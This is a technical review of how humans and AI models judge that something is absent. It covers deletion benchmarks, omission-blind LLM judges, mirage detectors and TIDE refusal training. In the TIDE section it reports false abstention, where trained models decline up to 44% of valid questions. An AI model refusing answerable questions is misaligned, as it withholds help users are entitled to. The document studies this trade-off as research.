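Suppose a program checks 200 X-rays, half of which show a fracture. It detects 90% of the fractures (its hit rate) and wrongly reports a fracture in 5% of the healthy bones (its false-alarm rate). It therefore reports nothing for 105 X-rays, of which 10 show a fracture and 95 show a healthy bone. So when the program reports nothing, there is about a 90% chance that the bone is healthy.

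In general, if p is the share of cases in which the thing is present, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate,

P(absent | no detection) = (1 − f)(1 − p) / [(1 − f)(1 − p) + (1 − h)p].

Now suppose that a software update shrinks the X-rays so much that every fracture disappears. The true hit rate is zero, and the program reports nothing for all 100 fractures as well as for 95 healthy bones. The correct figure is then 95/195, or about 49%, so a negative result is practically worthless. (If the program raised false alarms equally often on both groups, the figure would be exactly 50%.)

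A program that still assumes a hit rate of 90% will keep reporting 90% confidence. Its reasoning is valid, but its estimate of its own hit rate is wrong. The estimate can also be right on average but wrong for a particular case, for example if the program detects nearly all large fractures and no hairline ones.

In *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*, Mazor describes a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper smells nothing and concludes that the shop has none. To make sure, the shopper sniffs a mandarin, which tests the shopper's sense of smell but gives no information about whether the shop has durians.

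The same kind of check would help the program. If it assumes a 10% chance that the update has erased all fractures from its images, its expected hit rate is 81%, and a negative result means the bone is only 83% likely to be healthy. If it then detects a known fracture in a test image that went through the same software, it can rule out that possibility and return to 90%. The test fracture must be as fine as the ones it is looking for.

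### How people judge that something is absent

Mazor argues that people infer that something is missing by using a self-model, a simplified and mostly unconscious representation of what they would perceive in different situations. The evidence comes from experiments on detection, visual search and memory.

People asked whether a faint target appeared on a screen are slower and less confident when they say it was absent, even if they are right. The difference shrinks or reverses when experimenters make people miss targets by diverting their attention instead of degrading the picture. One explanation Mazor considers is that people can tell when their attention has lapsed, but not when information was blocked at an earlier stage. If so, people more easily notice that they missed a detail when they weren't attending to it than when it never reached them.

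In visual search, an orange shape stands out at once among red and green ones, however many of those there are. People are just as quick to say that there is no orange shape, although nothing stands out then. They behave as if they know they would have noticed one. With letters, people can misjudge what they would notice. A backwards N also stands out immediately among normal Ns, yet people search letter by letter before they conclude that there isn't one.

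A memory experiment by Strack, Förster and Werth (2005) is better evidence because it changed people's beliefs directly. The researchers led one group to believe that common words are easier to remember, and another group to believe that rare words are. Each group then became more likely to say that words of the supposedly memorable kind had not been on a list they had studied, because they believed they would have remembered them.

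The philosopher Anna Farennikova holds that people can perceive an absence directly, as a mismatch with what they expected. Someone who returns to a café table and finds their laptop gone doesn't seem to infer that it is missing. Mazor replies that a waiter standing in front of the table would also cause a mismatch, but the owner would not conclude that the laptop was gone. An out-of-distribution detector has the same limitation, because its score does not distinguish a removed object from a hidden one.

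Expectations also vary in precision. A missing J between I and K is obvious because the reader knows exactly what belongs there.

### Finding deleted lines

A language model can have an equally precise expectation if it receives the complete original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted, then asked them to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub. The two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could solve the task perfectly.

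The researchers scored the lists with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of deleted lines the model listed, FP the number of other lines it listed, and FN the number of deleted lines it missed. This prevents a model from doing well by copying out everything. If a 100-line poem has lost 10 lines, listing all 100 scores 20/110, or 18%.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
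|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

Models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can write out consecutive missing lines as one continuous passage, whereas scattered ones keep interrupting it. The two models tested with and without reasoning scored about 8% higher on average with it, but used about 8,000 more tokens per document. They may have been rewriting the original to compare it with the copy.

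Three of the models were much better at finding lines the researchers had added. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code changes. However, the added lines came from Harry Potter, so a model could spot them without comparing the two versions.

In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison fairer by using additions that fit in, putting invented legal clauses into contracts and invented code into code changes. Deletions were still harder to find. In the code changes, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 found nearly all the added lines, but their scores on deleted lines were generally far from perfect.

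### Why deletions might be harder to find

Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other tokens when it processes the current one. Attention can pick out the tokens of an added line, but a deleted line leaves none in the copy.

The order of the documents may affect whether a model notices a deleted line, even though the model also receives the original containing that line. In most language models, a token can draw only on earlier tokens. When the model processes a line added to the copy, it can compare that line with the original and find no match. When a line is missing from the copy, there is no token at that point to start the comparison, and the model processed the original before the copy began. Putting the copy first would test this explanation, because the deleted line would then appear as an extra line in the second document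 and should be about as easy to find as an addition.

Fu and colleagues tested their hypothesis by marking every gap with the words "missing line" in angle brackets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score (without reasoning) rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. Marking each gap with a row of underscores instead helped somewhat less.

The improvement fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. The markers also showed the models the location and number of the gaps, which would help under almost any explanation. The researchers did not examine the models' attention, and they call for studies that do.

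Another experiment, in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), suggests that models can miss omissions even when they have something to attend to. A leading model reviewed lists of words that were supposed to meet a given condition, with all 15 candidates in view, including any wrongly omitted. It flagged wrongly included words more often than correct ones, but its detection rate for wrongly omitted words was no higher than its false-alarm rate.

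### Newer results and omissions of meaning

In June 2026, the top entries on the official leaderboard for the benchmark from *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* were still the models from 2025. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about a standard format for describing AI tests, reran the benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 44.7% on code changes.

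At least for this model, the score on code changes was low because the model had difficulty ruling out lines that were not missing. It found 99.9% of the deleted lines, but it listed 13 lines per document when fewer than 4 were missing. With a more general prompt, it listed 26 lines per document, and the score fell to 23.4%.

These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025. After the first run went badly on long prompts, the researchers split the work into smaller batches and repeated the ones that failed. The score across all documents rose from 71% to 96%. Still, a standard language model found nearly all the deleted lines, so attention does not make the task impossible.

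Most omissions in practice are harder to find because the two texts don't match line by line. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written notes of medical consultations. Companies often have a second model, called a judge, check such notes against the transcript. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by a single error and measured how well judges told the flawed note from the correct one, where 50% is chance. Eight judge designs scored 79–94% when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% when a fact was missing.

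Rewording the prompt or having several judges vote did not solve the problem. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. This replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with specific expectations, like the J between I and K. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. This is an improvement, but it still misses most omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to AI judges.

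### Predicting what a missing input would change

In all these tests the model had the complete source. A model with only part of the evidence has to judge whether the rest would matter. Javadov and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models, on four tasks with two inputs each:

- naming a film's genres from its plot summary and its poster (the mm-IMDb dataset);
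- deciding whether a mathematical function is even, odd or neither, from its formula and its graph;
- finding the maximum flow through a network, from a table of numbers and a drawing;
- answering questions about a driving scene, with the views from six cameras split into two sets of three.

For each question, the experiment went as follows:

1. The model received one of the two inputs and answered the question.
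2. In the same reply, it gave the answer it expected to give if it also had the other input, and stated whether its present evidence was sufficient.
3. In a separate run, the model received both inputs and answered again.

Ten models, four tasks and two choices of missing input make 80 settings. The table shows the median for each task. The last column is the share of changed answers for which the model had described its evidence as insufficient.

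| Task | Predicted to change | Actually changed | Changes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| Even or odd function | 0% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Maximum flow | 0% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |

Answers changed more often than the models predicted in 78 of the 80 settings. In the other two, no answers changed at all.

A model with accurate beliefs could produce the gap between predicted and actual changes, even though the gap looks like overconfidence. Suppose a model expects a 30% chance of keeping its current list of genres and a 10% chance of switching to each of seven other lists. Its best single prediction is no change, yet it will change its answer 70% of the time.

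The claims about sufficiency avoid this problem because the model only has to report whether its evidence is enough to settle the question. They are therefore the better evidence, and they show that models miss most of the cases in which the missing input matters. When a model reported insufficient evidence about a film, its answer changed 77.6% of the time, only slightly more than the 70.1% for films in general, so these warnings were not very informative. For driving scenes, the figures were 100% and 28.7%, so the warnings were much more useful.

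Answers about films were also unstable. Adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change, although a looser rule lowered the median only to 62.9%. More seriously, asking for the self-report changed the open models' answers for about 60% of films, even when the inputs stayed the same. Much of the 70.1% may therefore have little to do with the poster's or summary's content. Javadov and colleagues count such changes anyway, because they are testing whether models can predict their own behaviour. The gap remained when they used the same prompt before and after restoring the input.

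The wording of the question also had a large effect. The standard prompt told models to repeat their answer if the other input would add nothing, and called this the expected response. Removing that sentence raised the median predicted change on films from 10.3% to 32.0% in the two models tested, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, still well below their actual rate of 68.8%. Across four alternative wordings, actual change exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 comparisons, equalled it in 8 and fell below it in 4. The prompt therefore explains only part of the gap on films.

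The main experiments ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Turning it on hardly changed the gap in two small Gemma models, but the larger models might behave differently.

The driving dataset has only 55 questions, so one question shifts a result by 1.8 percentage points, but it records which camera view contains the answer to each question. Models were more accurate with the set of views that included this one, by a median of 28 points. When they had all six views and named one set as the basis for their answer, they named the right set 97% of the time. They were evidently better at identifying the evidence they had than at recognizing when the evidence they needed was missing.

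Models also underestimated how often their answers about films depended on having both inputs. For 38% of these answers, neither the summary nor the poster alone led to the same result, but the models reported this for only 14%.

People can be fairly good at predicting how they would act with different information. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as if they hadn't seen it. The participants needed about as many guesses as players who really hadn't seen the solution, and hesitated in similar places. But they only had to imitate a general pattern of play while ignoring something they knew, whereas the models had to predict a specific answer based on evidence they had never received.

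### Do models know which inputs they can use?

The network task gives the clearest evidence that models misjudge how well they can read an input. The drawing and the table contain the same information, so a perfect reader of either would gain nothing from the other, and the models predicted almost no changes. But their success rate was a median of 32 percentage points higher with the table than with the drawing. Like the X-ray program after the update, they were right about what the input normally contains but misjudged their ability to detect it. Kim and Moon also found that models are poor at predicting which visual tasks they will find difficult.

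Knowing which types of input can arrive at all is a different ability. Javadov and colleagues' prompts named the missing poster or cameras, so the models did not have to infer that another input existed. The high mirage rates for missing images don't show whether models have this ability either, because those models could receive images.

A model can't learn from training alone which inputs it will receive in a particular product, because a developer can connect the same model to a microphone in one app and not in another. The software has to supply this information, for instance with a line in the prompt such as "No audio is available."

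Asking a model to list its inputs would only partly test what it knows. In the search experiments Mazor describes, people could not report that a uniquely coloured shape would catch their eye, yet they relied on this when deciding to stop looking. A model might likewise list its inputs wrongly but behave correctly, or the reverse. A better test would also use an app that passes the model only the transcript of a recording, ask the model about the speaker's tone of voice, and check whether it describes one.

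## Detecting unsupported questions and training models to decline

Developers have tried to stop mirages by looking for a warning sign in the model's hidden states, checking whether the picture fits the question before releasing the answer, or training the model to decline. All three methods work fairly well on the kinds of bad input their designers had in mind, but much less well on others.

### Looking for mirages in the hidden states

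A model can produce a mirage even when it has an image, by answering as if the image weren't there. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tested whether a probe can detect this. Nobody can observe it directly, because an answer that ignores the image may read exactly like one that uses it. The researchers therefore asked each question with and without the image and labelled the first answer by comparing the two:

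- If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, the answer counted as a mirage.
- If the reply without the image expressed uncertainty or asked for the image, the answer counted as genuine.
- If the model invented an answer without the image but replied differently with it, they left the case out.

These labels are only proxies for whether the model used the image. Suppose an X-ray shows a normal heart and the model reads it correctly, but would also have guessed "normal" without seeing it. The answer counts as a mirage even though the model used the image.

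A probe trained on such labels might just learn which topics tend to produce mirages. To prevent this, the team had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. If the original and its rewordings led to at least one mirage and one genuine answer, the team kept one example of each as a contrastive pair. Both examples in a pair have the same image and almost the same question, so the probe can't use the topic to predict the label.

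The table shows how well different classifiers did after training on these pairs, with questions from three benchmarks combined. Guessing would get 50%.

| Classifier | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the answer only | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Linear probe, one run with the image | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Difference probe, runs with and without the image | 91.8% | 77.4% |

The probe that reads a single run beat the word-based classifier by only 7 to 9 percentage points. The paper states that such probes beat the classifier on every benchmark and in every part of the network, but its appendix contains an exception, where the probe scored 63.3% and the classifier 66.7%. That comparison had only 18 contrastive examples.

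The difference probe does much better because it has more information. It reads

Δh = h(with image) − h(without image),

where h is the hidden state, so it needs a matched pair of runs for every question. But the labels also came from comparing the replies with and without the image. Anyone who has run the model both ways can compare the replies directly and doesn't need a probe.

None of the researchers' probes detected a signal in the vision encoder or the adapter. For the contrastive pairs, no probe on the encoder's output could have worked, because the encoder processes the image without the question and so produces the same output for both examples in a pair. The difference between a mirage and a genuine answer must arise later, in the language model.

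Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. In one, the model forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that. In the other, it answers from the wording of the question alone. Their main evidence is that the probes generally worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images. They measured how much a question's wording helps with

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

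For Ovis, this measure averaged 1.20 on the university-level questions of MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the wording made the correct answer less likely. The researchers infer that mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from false pictures, while both causes contribute on the other benchmarks, which makes the signal there less clear.

If so, training a probe only on the questions in those benchmarks that need an image should have raised its accuracy, but accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. The researchers reply that people and models may differ about which questions need an image. They present the two causes as a hypothesis, which they have not tested by altering the hidden states.

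### Hidden states that separate answerable questions

A picture can also be intact and relevant but not contain the answer. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, studied this with 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. They removed questions whose wording gave away that they were unanswerable. When the task was just to answer, eight open models declined only 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and three commercial models declined 16.3%.

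The same models did far better when asked whether each question was answerable. The open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the commercial models 94.9%. Part of this gain reflects a general tendency to reject questions, since the commercial models also rejected about 32% of the answerable ones.

But the hidden states did differ between answerable and unanswerable questions. He and Chen asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to judge whether questions were answerable, and averaged the hidden states for each group. They then measured where new questions fell along the line between the two averages. Even when the model was answering questions rather than judging them, this score separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 90% (guessing gives 50%).

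The Rep2Act training method makes the model write "answerable" or "unanswerable" before anything else. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model chose correctly 86% of the time, up from 57%, and the 7-billion-parameter model 89%, up from 59%. On two benchmarks from other researchers, however, the smaller model chose correctly only 57% and 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Most of what it had learned was specific to the kind of question in its training data.

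Kim, Song and Lim (2026), *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, also found no signal that did much better than chance on UNK-VQA, one of those benchmarks. They tried an older model's confidence, the similarity between image and question, several probes, and combinations of these, and AUROC was always between 50% and 54%.

In one test, they covered the part of the picture that the question was about and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. It fell by 0.14 on average, against 0.03 when they covered a random area of the same size, so the model was clearly using the picture. But the size of the fall separated answerable from unanswerable questions only about as well as chance (AUROC 50.04%), which suggests that a model can rely heavily on a picture that doesn't contain the answer.

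This result is only partly about perceptual gaps. The image lacked the necessary information in 23% of the unanswerable questions in the sample. The others had several plausible answers, were hard to understand or required specialist knowledge.

The useful signal may depend on why a question is unanswerable. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found some features that were more active when a model correctly declined and others that were more active when it correctly answered. They then strengthened the first group and weakened the second while the model read the question.

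On UNK-VQA, this raised correct refusals from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered correct answers from 37.5% to 31.5%. (Simply telling the model to decline when the evidence was insufficient raised refusals to 93.8% and left only 6.1% of the answerable questions correct.)

A second benchmark pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version, and a model must handle both correctly to get the pair right. When the unanswerable version didn't fit the picture, the altered model got 57.6% of pairs right, up from 53.4%. When the question fit the picture but the correct answer was missing from the options, it got only 30.2%, while a simple threshold on the model's token probabilities got 41.3%. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single signal governs the decision to decline.

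### Checking the picture before releasing the answer

A separate program can compare the picture with the question without access to the model's hidden states. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, use a version of CLIP for this, because it can score how well a picture matches a text. Their method, called TC-LIA, works as follows:

1. CLIP turns the question into a vector.
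2. At each of the image encoder's 32 layers, the program measures the cosine similarity between that vector and every patch of the picture, and averages the ten highest values.
3. It averages these results over the later 16 layers ("late"), subtracts the average for the first 16 ("gain"), and fits a line through all 32 ("slope").
4. It combines them with CLIP's ordinary similarity between the question and the whole picture ("final"):

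score = 0.50 × final + 0.25 × late + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope.

5. If the score is below a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

Patches showing what the question asks about should match the question better in later layers. In a check on five types of question, the average similarity started at about 0.12 for all pictures, then rose to about 0.20 for the right pictures and stayed at 0.12–0.14 for the wrong ones.

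Suppose the right picture has a final similarity of 0.27 and a late average of 0.20, while a wrong one has 0.15 and 0.13. Both have an early average of 0.12. Leaving out the slope, the right picture scores

0.50 × 0.27 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.08 ≈ 0.20,

and the wrong one about 0.11.

The test paired each of 4,751 questions with four images: the right image, a wrong image from the same domain (such as another patient's X-ray), a wrong image from a different domain, and a black image. A simple check on brightness and contrast caught the black images.

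Miah and colleagues define the mirage rate as the share of all inputs for which an answer to an invalid one gets through. Since three quarters of the inputs are invalid, a system that answers everything has a rate of exactly 75%. The 14 models they tested had rates of 57.3–75.0%, and TC-LIA alone reduced this to 7.5%. Dividing by 0.75 gives the share of invalid inputs that got through:

7.5% / 0.75 = 10%.

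The same conversion turns 57.3–75.0% into 76–100%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first figures count replies in which a judge found no sign of doubt, whereas the 7.5% counts inputs that the program let through, some of which a model might still decline.

The paper also reports 83.5% accuracy at sorting inputs into matching, unrelated and blank, not at answering questions. A program that recognized black pictures and called everything else unrelated would score 75% without ever letting a question be answered.

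TC-LIA misclassifies 16.5% of inputs. Invalid inputs that it accepts account for 7.5 percentage points of that. Nearly all of the other 9 points must be valid pictures that it rejects, since it rarely confuses unrelated pictures with blank ones. Valid pictures make up 25% of the inputs, so TC-LIA rejects about 35% of them.

The researchers also trained a classifier that combines TC-LIA with other signals, including the model's assessment of whether the picture fits the question. The classifier raised accuracy to 84.5–88.4%, with mirage rates of 5.9–7.2%. By the same calculation, the most accurate version still rejects about a fifth of valid pictures.

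The layer-by-layer analysis contributes little. In one comparison without black pictures, the ordinary whole-picture similarity alone had an AUROC of 82.4%, compared with 81.4% for the full score. With the blank check added, the similarity from a different encoder, SigLIP, reached 90.8%, compared with 88.0% for TC-LIA.

Miah and colleagues compared several other methods, though not always on exactly the same inputs:

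- *CLIP-UP* (2025) feeds a CLIP-based measure of how well the picture and question match into the model itself. As a detector, it had an AUROC of 78.2%.
- *HALP* (2026) uses probes to predict hallucinations before the model writes a single token. A similar probe reached 90.3%, but only 81.3% when it read a layer that the researchers had not selected for performance.
- Sampling 11 answers and checking whether they agreed in meaning got only 60.6%, so disagreement between answers is a poor sign that the picture is wrong.

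TC-LIA works best when the picture is obviously wrong. Its AUROC averages about 92% for pictures from other domains. When it had to distinguish the right chest X-ray from another patient's in the ReXVQA benchmark, its AUROC was 49.7%, no better than guessing. A hospital would particularly want to catch this mix-up, but any chest X-ray looks relevant to a question about a chest X-ray.

The researchers propose substituting a black image when none arrives, so that the check for blank images catches it. This is sensible for a service that answers only questions about pictures, but in a general chat app it would also block ordinary text questions.

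### Training with pictures that don't support the question

A detector can only block an answer, whereas training can change what the model writes. Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not determine how a model responds to missing or wrong images, and their two-stage method, TIDE, adds examples of these cases.

The first stage trains the adapter between the encoder and the language model to match questions with the right pictures. Each question comes with five candidates: its own picture, a wrong one from the same domain, a wrong one from another domain, and two that belong to other questions. If s₀ is the cosine similarity between the question and its own picture, and s₁ to s₄ are the similarities for the others, the loss is

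−log [exp(s₀/0.2) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/0.2)].

If the right picture has a similarity of 0.5 and the other four have 0.1, the fraction is 65% and the loss is 0.43. If all five similarities are equal, the loss is log 5, or 1.61.

The second stage trains small adapters inside the language model on 3,000 questions, each paired with four pictures. The target response is the correct answer for the right picture and a statement that the picture is blank for a black one. For either kind of wrong picture, the target is a statement that the picture doesn't show what the question asks about.

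A theorem in the paper shows that a model that ignores pictures can't be optimal under a loss that includes a contrast between pictures. But it concerns a different contrast from the one in the first stage. Its score for a picture v, question q and answer a is

A(v) = log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, no picture).

A model that ignores pictures gives every candidate the same score, so its loss stays at log K, where K is the number of candidates. The similarity score in the actual recipe doesn't involve the answer, so the proof doesn't cover it, as Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge.

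The theorem's contrast also can't teach a model how to respond without a picture, so the theorem doesn't explain why TIDE works. The second term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out of the loss. When the team trained a model with this contrast in an earlier study, mirages on invalid inputs fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%, according to a judge that read only the answers.

### How well the trained models decline

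The main test used 1,000 new questions with the same four kinds of input. GPT-5.5 judged the answers using captions of the pictures the model had received. It didn't count an answer as a mirage if the answer correctly described a wrong picture.

In 15 training runs on ten base models, the mirage rate fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. These are percentages of the invalid inputs only, so the comparable figure for TC-LIA is 10%, not 7.5%. The table gives the average of four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

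| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black picture, mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong picture from another domain, mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong picture from the same domain, mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right picture, model declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the remaining mirages involve wrong pictures from the same domain. A model can recognize a black picture, and often a picture from another domain, without reading the question. But to reject another patient's X-ray, it has to work out that this image doesn't support the question.

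Training a model to decline can also make it decline when the picture is valid, an error called false abstention. The four Qwen runs differed only in their random seed, yet false abstention ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. A run on InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but it declined 44.3% of valid questions and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

Developers can adjust this trade-off after training. In one Qwen run, making the first token of a refusal less likely reduced false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, while mirages rose from about 6% to 10.3%.

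The trained model's mirage rate also fell on MMStar, a separate benchmark for which the team built wrong and blank inputs differently. It dropped from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy barely changed (from 56.3% to 56.7%). An instruction to answer directly doubled the original Qwen model's mirage rate to 90%, but raised the trained model's only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

The judge seems to overcount mirages. Human labels on a sample of 420 answers implied a mirage rate of about 25%, while the judge's labels implied 39%. By the human labels, the trained model's rate was still far lower than the original model's (11.8% against 39.4%).

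In one comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a SigLIP-based detector matched TIDE's mirage rate of 6.0%, with false abstention of 25.8% compared with 29.2% for the trained model. But the trained model answered 45.4% of the valid questions correctly, while the original model got 38.4% with the detector and 55.2% without it. Qwen had the lowest mirage rate to begin with, which helps a detector because some of the bad inputs it misses don't lead to mirages. Across 13 other comparisons with false abstention held equal, training produced significantly fewer mirages in nine and the detector in one.

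### Which training examples matter

To find out what makes TIDE work, Ahmed and colleagues repeated the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples. Every set included questions with the right pictures. The first three numeric columns show the mirage rate for each kind of invalid input, and the last shows false abstention.

| Added examples | Black | Same domain | Other domain | Valid but declined |
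|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Black pictures | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Wrong pictures, same domain | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Wrong pictures, other domain | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Both kinds of wrong picture | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| Black and both kinds of wrong picture | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Unanswerable questions about valid pictures | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

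The model in the last row learned to decline questions that were unanswerable in themselves, but it still produced mirages for most black and wrong pictures. Its training also has to include questions that it should decline because of the picture.

The wrong pictures don't have to be chosen carefully, though. With random pictures in place of the chosen pairs, the overall mirage rate was 5.8%, about the same as the 6.1% for the full set. Using the same refusal sentence for every invalid input also made no significant difference.

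None of these runs included the first stage, so the contrast between pictures isn't necessary for most of the benefit. By itself, the first stage raised Qwen's mirage rate on the main test from 45.0% to 72.6%. Adding it before the second stage may help a little on unfamiliar data, since the mirage rate on MMStar was 5.2% with it and 7.3% without.

### Gaps that nobody anticipated

All of these methods depend on someone having thought of the problem in advance, but they need different things.

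| Method | Needed in advance | Needed for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Single-run probe | Labelled mirages from the same model | The model's hidden states |
| Difference probe | Labelled mirages from the same model | Hidden states from runs with and without the picture |
| TC-LIA | A threshold for how well a picture should match the question | The picture and the question |
| TIDE | Examples of invalid pictures with suitable refusals | Nothing extra |

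TC-LIA needs the least preparation because it doesn't require examples of each failure. But it depends on bad inputs looking blank or irrelevant to the question. The probes are meant to detect when the model isn't using the picture, so they can't be expected to flag cases where it relies on a picture that has lost an important detail.

The TIDE experiments with different training examples show what happens when developers overlook a kind of failure. A model trained only on black pictures handled those perfectly but still produced mirages for 92% of wrong pictures. Training on wrong pictures from the same domain carried over well to wrong pictures from other domains, which are easier to recognize as wrong.

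The method generalizes better to new subjects. When the researchers left one of the ten domains out of training and tested the model on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, close to the 8.5% when the full recipe included all ten. A developer can therefore miss a subject in training without much harm, as long as the training covers the type of failure.

Blurred pictures are a partial exception. The training included none, yet the share of questions that the second-stage model declined rose from 22.2% to 74.8% as valid pictures became blurrier. It had evidently learned something more general than recognizing black or mismatched pictures. However, the higher refusal rate doesn't show that it declined the right questions. A blurred photo of a bus is still good enough to answer "What kind of vehicle is this?" but not to read the number plate.

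Even a failed upload differs slightly from the blank inputs in TIDE's training, because a black picture still gives the model image tokens and a failed upload gives it none. A developer who wants the model to handle both should train and test it on both.

An image of a prescription that has lost its decimal point would probably pass every check. The image is relevant to the question, the model uses it, and it shows a legible dose, so neither TC-LIA nor a model trained with TIDE is likely to catch the missing point. A detector could be trained on examples to recognize the damage, but only if blurred traces of the point are visible.

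## Finding a gap by checking against a second source

If resizing an image of a prescription erases the decimal point in the dose, the resized image can pass every check run on it. The pharmacy's own record didn't go through the resizing, so it can still show the right dose.

Of the earlier 1,000 prescriptions that looked like "15 mg", 100 were actually written for 1.5 mg. If the pharmacy's record gives the other dose by mistake 5% of the time, it differs from the model's reading on 95 of the 100 misread prescriptions and on 45 of the 900 correct ones. The model misread the prescription in about 68% of these 140 cases.

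In the collision argument, two different pages x and x′ have f(x) = f(x′). A second source s can still have s(x) ≠ s(x′), so a monitor that receives both f(x) and s(x) can respond differently to the two pages. This works only if s gets its information about the page without going through f. If the pharmacist typed the record from the same shrunken scan, the record also contains 15, and there is no contradiction to detect.

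### Shared blind spots

Suppose two detectors look for the same 1,000 objects and each misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of the objects (10% × 10%), or 10 in total, and each detector finds 90 of the 100 that the other missed. If they miss the same 100 objects, they never disagree. Perfect agreement could therefore mean that both detectors found everything or that both missed the same objects.

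Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two error rates p₁ and p₂ whose errors have a correlation of ρ:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two detectors each miss 10% of inputs, both miss the same input 1% + ρ × 9% of the time, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Even a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 3.7%.

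Gorbett and colleagues used the formula to study pairs of language models judging whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families helped little or not at all, although people often assume that a checker from a different company will make different mistakes. With one type of probe used to read the models' judgements, errors were less correlated across families than within them (0.26 against 0.36), but both models accepted the same false statement almost as often (8.9% of the time against 9.8%). With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

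The formula shows why the benefit is so small. For two detectors with 10% error rates, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one detector's error rate instead reduces them to 2.9%. A more accurate checker may therefore be better than a more different one, though *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

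### Comparing sensors

Self-driving cars often carry both cameras and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The two sensors work on different physical principles, so we might expect them to miss different things.

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. It compared which objects a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector found in the same scenes. Both found 37.8% of the objects, only the camera found 8.6%, only LiDAR found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. The last column of the table shows how many objects both would miss if their misses were independent, calculated by multiplying their miss rates.

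| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
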